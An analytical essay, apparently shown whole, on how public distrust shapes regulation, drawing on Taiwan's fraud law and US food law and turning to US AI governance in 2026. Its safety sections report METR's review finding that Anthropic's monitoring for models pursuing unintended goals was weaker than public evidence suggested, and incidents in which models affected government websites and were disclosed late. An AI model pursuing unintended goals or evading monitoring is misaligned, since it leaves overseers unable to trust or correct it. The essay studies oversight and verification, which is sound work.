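The assembly provides a rare measurement of trust in an institution. The share of participants who trusted the digital ministry rose from 59% to 68.2%. But the organisers asked at the end of an event that the ministry had paid for and most people had enjoyed, and they had no comparison group. Even if the assembly permanently won over everyone whose answer changed, that would be about 40 people in a country of 23 million. The ministry's *針對堵詐、阻詐成效（第二季）書面報告* (July 2024) quotes a complaint that 81% of respondents to an online poll were dissatisfied with the ministry, though online polls are unreliable.

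AI could make deliberation affordable for many more people, and some newer studies have measured its effects. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied people who lose a decision, whose acceptance matters most for legitimacy. They recruited 181 online workers and randomly varied whether participants gave an AI a 45-minute spoken interview about their lives and political views, and whether they explored a chart of interviewees. The chart placed interviewees by how much the AI predicted they would support a policy, such as a $30 minimum wage, and participants played recordings of them describing their own experiences. All participants then faced decisions that went against their stated preferences.

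People who had used the chart considered the decisions more legitimate, trusted the process more and felt they understood others better. They weren't consistently more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them, and seeing the range of views sometimes made divisions more obvious. No real policy depended on the result, so they lost nothing if the decision went against them. It's also unclear how much the AI contributed, because hearing another person's voice may account for most of the effect.

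AI can also run discussions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2023 study in which people rated discussions led by an automated moderator about as highly as those led by a human. In a 2024 experiment by Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, British participants preferred an AI's summary of their group's common ground to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The groups were also less divided afterwards. However, the way a program combines opinions matters as much as whether it uses AI. Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which a method from voting theory left people feeling better represented than Polis's summary did.

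*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a harder test, held in 2024 during the war in Gaza. About 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used AI to draft joint statements, which the organisers ranked partly by their support in the group that liked them least. The final statements had at least 84% support on each side. This is impressive given the circumstances, but all the participants already worked for peace. The method can find existing agreement among people willing to look for it, but the study provides no evidence that it works with people who refuse to take part.

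### What both cases needed

In both countries, officials could check the facts even when the public couldn't. Wiley's chemists could measure the alcohol in a bottle of medicine, and Taiwanese police could count complaints and trace accounts. Such checks didn't depend on good newspapers or social media. Where there was no agreed test, as with the long-term effects of preservatives in 1906, experts disagreed and each industry quoted the ones it agreed with.

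Governments also had to overcome opposition from the firms the rules covered. Some meat packers stood to gain from inspection, but patent medicine makers did not, and they escaped effective control for another 32 years. In Taiwan, the main targets were foreign platforms with little support from local voters, and banks were already losing time and customers to fraud. A government facing a large domestic industry that profits from confusion would find this harder.

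Neither issue deeply divided the main parties. Food regulation wasn't especially partisan before 1906. In 2024 Taiwan's opposition controlled parliament and was fighting the government bitterly over parliament's powers, but still passed the fraud law. *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading* (Chung, 2024) shows an opposition politician bringing down the gavel. Almost everyone knows somebody who has received a scam message, and no party wants to defend scammers. A rule that one party sees as a threat to its supporters would lack this advantage, however good the deliberation.

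Both countries also had a government that could enforce the laws it passed. The old American state food laws dealt with the same products and the same poor information, but many had no effect because nobody was responsible for enforcing them. Public participation can't replace the capacity to enforce laws. The largest conversation in Gelauff's data had more than 33,000 participants and helped a new German political movement, Aufstehen, find out what its supporters wanted, but the movement faded within about a year.

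These conditions come from two successes, which are poor evidence of how often low-trust societies succeed. Historians and foreign visitors pay less attention to failures, such as food laws that never passed or online consultations that didn't work. A fairer test would take every country with a serious fraud problem in 2023 and compare those that passed effective rules with those that didn't. The two cases do show that a society can make good rules even when its information is bad.

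They also suggest that a first law can be quite poor if there is time to improve it. The Americans took 27 years to pass one and another 32 to make companies test drugs for safety, which they did only after a disaster. That was a terrible way to learn, but the harm came from only one product, investigators could identify the cause, and the FDA could still collect most of the bottles.

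## Governing advanced AI in the United States in 2026

Congress took 27 years to pass its first national food and drug law. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, doubts that pace is fast enough for AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

Link 4 of the chain is the claim that a weakened government will find advanced AI harder to govern. Testing it means asking what the job requires. A government would need at least:

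1. reliable knowledge of what AI systems can do and how they behave, including systems that companies use internally but haven't released
2. a political mandate that lasts after the next election
3. enforcement that can change the behaviour of very rich companies
4. agreements that rival companies and countries can check, since each will otherwise suspect the others of racing ahead

Of the four, the mandate depends most directly on public trust.

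### What Americans want from a government they doubt

In a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly.

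| Share with little or no confidence in | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI, 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| Government to regulate AI, 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to use AI responsibly, 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to use AI responsibly, 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Doubt about the government's regulation of AI was more common among Republicans under Joe Biden and became more common among Democrats under Donald Trump. The parties switched in much the same way on whether officials had counted votes properly, so most of the change probably reflects who is president rather than anything people learned about AI regulation. But doubt is common even within the president's own party, at 54% of Democrats under Biden and 61% of Republicans under Trump.

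Most Americans nevertheless want this government to do more to regulate AI. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of 1,330 citizens surveyed in February and March thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% thought it had done too much. Majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) said it had done too little, as did 43% of people who expected AI's effects to be very positive. In a Quinnipiac poll described by TechRadar, 74% wanted more government regulation of AI.

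If 67% of adults doubt the government's ability to regulate AI and 65% want more regulation, at least 32% of adults must hold both views, and the true share is probably larger.

Survey respondents can support "more regulation" without weighing its drawbacks, and their support may shrink when a particular rule has visible ones. In Taiwan's citizens' assembly, support for strict rules on platforms fell after participants heard the arguments. Respondents to the Annenberg survey judged whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. The gap between the parties was smallest on AI regulation, which is encouraging for anyone trying to build a lasting mandate. It was still very large at 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy.

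People in other countries also doubt their regulators. The OECD asked people how likely their national government was to regulate new technologies, "for example artificial intelligence", in a way that helps people and businesses use them responsibly. On average, 42% thought it likely. By comparison, 51% expected their government to be ready to protect lives in a large emergency, and 34% thought it balances the interests of present and future generations.

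A country's general level of trust is a poor guide to its views on AI. Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026), in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, compared Denmark, where 67% of people tend to trust parliament, with Romania, where 25% do. Romanians trusted AI slightly more than Danes did and rated the safeguards around it as more adequate (4.2 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale). The Romanian sample had too many graduates and city-dwellers, which may explain some of the difference. Still, politicians could better predict support for AI rules by polling people on those rules than on their trust in parliament.

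### Why distrust can create a demand for rules

It seems odd to ask for more from a government you don't believe in. Aghion, Algan and colleagues, in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), built an economic model in which it makes sense. It works as follows:

1. People grow up either honest or dishonest. They can then start a business or do routine work, which earns nothing in the model. Businesses earn between 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. A dishonest owner's business also does more than 1 in damage to society, for example through pollution or dangerous products.
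2. People vote on whether new businesses should need an official's permission.
3. Officials come from the same population and can't tell who is honest. An honest official plays safe and refuses everybody. A dishonest one sells permits.
4. A higher bribe earns more from each buyer but attracts fewer buyers. If the bribe is *b*, the share of dishonest owners who can profitably pay it is 1 − *b*, and *b*(1 − *b*) is largest when *b* is 0.5. Honest owners refuse to pay.

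This system of regulation keeps out every honest business and admits the dishonest ones that can afford a bribe. Voters may still prefer it to no regulation. The table shows the average gain or loss per person if each dishonest business does 1.5 in damage.

| Share of people who are dishonest | Without regulation | With corrupt regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.35 | 0.00 |
| 37% | −0.05 | −0.05 |
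| 50% | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| 100% | −1.00 | −0.38 |

With these numbers, voters choose regulation once more than about 37% of people are dishonest. Even if everyone is dishonest, corrupt officials still do some good, because the bribe keeps out the half of harmful businesses that earn too little to pay it.

People in that society would like even tighter control, since a total ban would eliminate the loss. They know the officials are corrupt, but they fear the businesses more.

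Regulation then makes the distrust permanent. In the wholly dishonest society, a dishonest person can expect to earn 0.125 from business and 0.25 from bribes, while an honest person earns neither, so parents have no reason to raise honest children. Where most people are honest, officials have no permits to sell, and honesty pays slightly better. A society can therefore settle into either high trust with few rules or low trust with heavy, badly run regulation.

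The data partly support this. Across 57 countries, distrust of other people accounts for about a third of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a business legally, but the pattern disappears when Aghion and colleagues look only at poor countries. In surveys of individuals, people with no confidence in major companies scored 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of wanting the government to take more responsibility. Distrust of civil servants made no detectable difference.

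That last result matches the American polls rather well. Distrust of AI companies would create demand for rules, and distrust of the government wouldn't cancel it. But the 0.2-point effect is small, the questions were about the economy in general, and Aghion and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with distrust causing the demand but doesn't prove it. *Trust and Regulation* (Pinotti, 2009) adds that studies which ignore trust may misjudge the effects of regulation. A low-trust country might have both many rules and bad outcomes even if the rules didn't cause the outcomes.

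The model also leaves out much of what matters for governing AI. Voters automatically get the policy that is best for them, so no company lobbies and no bill dies in committee. Officials fail because they take bribes, whereas an AI regulator might fail because it doesn't understand what it is inspecting. Officials in the model can admit or refuse a business but can't inspect it. People also know exactly how many of their neighbours are dishonest, so the model doesn't cover link 2, where forged recordings or false rumours make people too suspicious.

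### From a call to slow down to a voluntary accord

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the public statements amounted to an illegal deal among competitors. The suspicion has some basis, since customers usually lose when rivals agree to stop improving their products. But under American antitrust law, a claim like this generally requires an actual agreement, and companies may jointly ask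 the government for a law. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. Whatever the courts decide, the suit gives companies a reason to be careful about coordinating privately, which makes legislation more important.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Under its main terms, each company promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord left open whether Congress should later turn these steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,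 sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

The goodwill didn't last long. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Amodei attended the gathering without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published a blog post the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies concerned after completing its reviews. Companies also complain that the government's process for reporting incidents is unclear. Both accounts could be true, but with a legal deadline for reporting, nobody would have had to guess at motives.

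On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators working inside the companies with employee-like access. The law would also limit how fast AI can speed up its own development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes this limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Under the law, the government could block training or release. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

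A waiting period helps only if someone uses it to test the model and can extend it when the developer's answers are inadequate. Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market because each inadequate reply from the company restarted the FDA's 60-day deadline for objecting.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. As VandeHei and Allen report it, he argues that fixed testing costs favor large companies. If testing a model costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of that on the test, but a start-up with $20 million can't afford it. Sacks added that such rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

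The force of this objection depends on whom the law would cover. A law that applied only to the most capable models would spare most start-ups. It would also leave out smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, which safety advocates worry about. Legislators can't fully answer both complaints with one capability threshold.

Anthropic's record is mixed evidence on whether it wants regulation to protect it from competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that federal law should mainly be a floor, leaving states free to go further, and that companies should remain liable for harm caused by carelessness. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would be unlikely to propose this. But Amodei also supports tighter controls on chips for China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's rivals. And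 according to Curi, an earlier bill from the company would have overridden state AI laws, though a senior employee later walked parts of it back.

A company's proposal can be good even when it serves the company's interests. The large meat packers of 1906 wanted inspection because it brought customers back, and the inspection was still worth having. Asking which parts of a proposal would cost the company money is a more useful test.

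### Mandates that end with an election

A change of president has already ended one set of federal AI rules in the United States. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A voluntary accord is even weaker, since it depends on the current goodwill of its signatories.

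State laws are harder to undo, and California and New York have both passed laws on the safety of advanced models. But the penalties are small. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The federal government has also tried to restrain the states. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. That December, Trump created a task force to challenge such laws in court and told officials to consider withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

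AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on elections. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency with reasons to highlight American disorder, cites a Wall Street Journal report that more than $100 million has gone to groups that oppose strict regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz back one of these groups, Leading the Future. It reportedly spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February that it was giving $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

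Political advertising rarely changes many votes in general elections, though it can have more effect in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. But it may influence legislation without changing any votes, because a legislator in another state who sees $8 million spent against one sponsor of a safety law may decide to work on something else. Nobody has measured this deterrent effect, and it would be hard to detect because it would consist of bills not being introduced.

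Brockman also signed the White House accord, and in November he and Altman wrote a memo calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. It is consistent to want strict federal rules and oppose state ones, but lawmakers may find that position hard to believe from someone who funds campaigns against the people who wrote existing rules. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, told Curi, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe." Khanna, like others, uses this distrust to argue for regulation.

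### Safety evidence the public can't see

The best outside evidence about an advanced AI developer in 2026 came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended goals. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

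METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read everything available would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably.

METR's second assessment, published on 5 November, used internal company data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern, especially for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down. But readers can't tell whether a redaction was justified or just convenient for Anthropic, and they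 have to trust METR about the evidence they can't see.

These reviews are clearly better than companies' unexamined claims about themselves, but they depend on the company's permission. METR could publish its conclusions, including unflattering ones, but Anthropic decided which evidence the public saw. A government inspector with a legal right to the full record could at least report to a congressional committee that had also read it.

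Lack of access makes it harder to interpret events that may have nothing to do with AI. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

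The NSA's outage was indirectly connected to AI. Organisations were hurrying to repair software flaws that AI had found, and hurried repairs can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed the outage on such a repair. An official who says that an outage was not an attack but was partly due to AI is asking the public to accept a fine distinction. Most of the public doubts the government, and the companies concerned had recently disclosed other incidents late. The episode illustrates why reliable incident reports matter, but it isn't evidence of declining trust, because nobody surveyed people before and after it.

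### The European Union has a law but has postponed part of it

Unlike Congress, the European Union has passed a general AI law, the AI Act of 2024. Its strictest duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July moved the two main deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

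The delay is more relevant to enforcement than to distrust. European officials had argued that the technical standards needed for compliance weren't ready, and businesses had pressed for simpler rules. A government can have a mandate to pass a law but lack the capacity to apply it. But the postponement is weak evidence about governing the most advanced models, because the Act's separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI, including assessing serious risks from the most capable systems, have applied since August 2025.

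The comparison weakens a simple version of link 4, in which low trust in government prevents AI laws. The EU has an AI law even though trust is also low in many of its member states. An American law would also face some of the same problems as the EU's after it passed, whatever voters thought of Congress.

### Does distrust block good rules?

VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Companies feared collusion charges, officials thought executives were hiding things, and some lawmakers saw executives' warnings as self-serving. Such distrust makes agreement difficult.

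Eleven weeks is a very short time to pass a law, though, and other explanations fit the delay at least as well. The president preferred self-policing, rich companies spent money to oppose regulation, and politicians disagreed about how much a slowdown would help China. Public distrust did not obviously contribute to any of these. In the polls, distrust accompanies support for more rules, and Khanna's complaint shows the same pattern in Congress. The 2026 record is therefore only weak evidence that low public trust stopped the United States from governing AI.

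More plausibly, distrust leads people to demand rules but makes those rules worse. Legislators who don't trust a regulator may write technical details into the law, which prevents the agency from adapting when the technology changes. They may also give it a small budget or let companies choose their own examiners. Voters who distrust companies may reward the harshest-sounding proposal over the one that is easiest to enforce. This fits the bad outcome in Aghion and colleagues' model, where people rationally support regulation that works poorly. The claim can't yet be tested in the United States, because Congress hasn't passed a law whose quality anyone could judge.

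Passing a law might not repair trust either. *Externalities and Distrust*, by Daniele, Martinangeli and colleagues, proposes a theory in which regulation disappoints people on both sides. Those who worry most about a harm blame the government for rules that are too lenient, and those who worry least resent having to obey them. A sensible compromise on AI could therefore reduce trust in the government among both people who want a complete halt and people who want no limits. If so, a fall in trust after an AI law would be poor evidence that the law had failed.

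### Inspection in place of trust

Governments that deeply distrust each other have sometimes made agreements that worked. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban their medium-range land-based missiles, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles and kept a team outside one of the other's missile factories to check what left it, so neither had to rely on the other's promises. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after signing it.

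AI models are harder to count than missiles because a company can copy one in minutes, and testers can miss some of a model's abilities. Inspectors may do best to check the large data centres and specialised chips that training requires. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare the snapshots with the training the company had declared.

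Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a company secretly uses 2% of the chips in a data centre for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 100 chips at random, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one that was used for the run. With 200 chips, the chance is 98%. If the company does the training in a data centre that inspectors don't know about, the chance is zero. Random checks can therefore replace trust only at declared or discovered sites, and finding other sites takes good intelligence or records of who buys advanced chips.

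Inspection also requires people to trust the inspector, and that depends on who pays the inspector. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported that dirty plants met the standard. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

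The White House accord promises an "independent external auditor", but if companies pick and pay their own auditors, the arrangement will be roughly the one that failed in Gujarat. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund would cost little and wouldn't depend on the public trusting either the companies or the government. But AI evaluators have no test for whether a model would behave dangerously when it matters that is as settled as the method Gujarat's auditors used to measure smoke, so even an honest evaluator may give the wrong answer.

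Arms control has partly faced the problem of secrecy. In the 1990s, American, Russian and international experts designed equipment that could measure a nuclear component and show whether it passed without revealing its design. An AI evaluator could similarly certify that a company had met a safety threshold without revealing the company's methods. METR's redacted reports already do something like this, but a reader who doubts METR has no second inspector to consult. Such summaries would be easier to believe if inspectors from rival organisations each had full access.

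Commentators disagree about how much of this the United States needs to coordinate with other countries. Amodei wants coordination with China but emphasizes American law more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. On that view, a domestic law isn't enough, and both countries would need a way to check each other's data centres. Amodei notes that the White House has so far taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help in an emergency, but it can't show whether either country is keeping a promise because it carries only what each side chooses to report.
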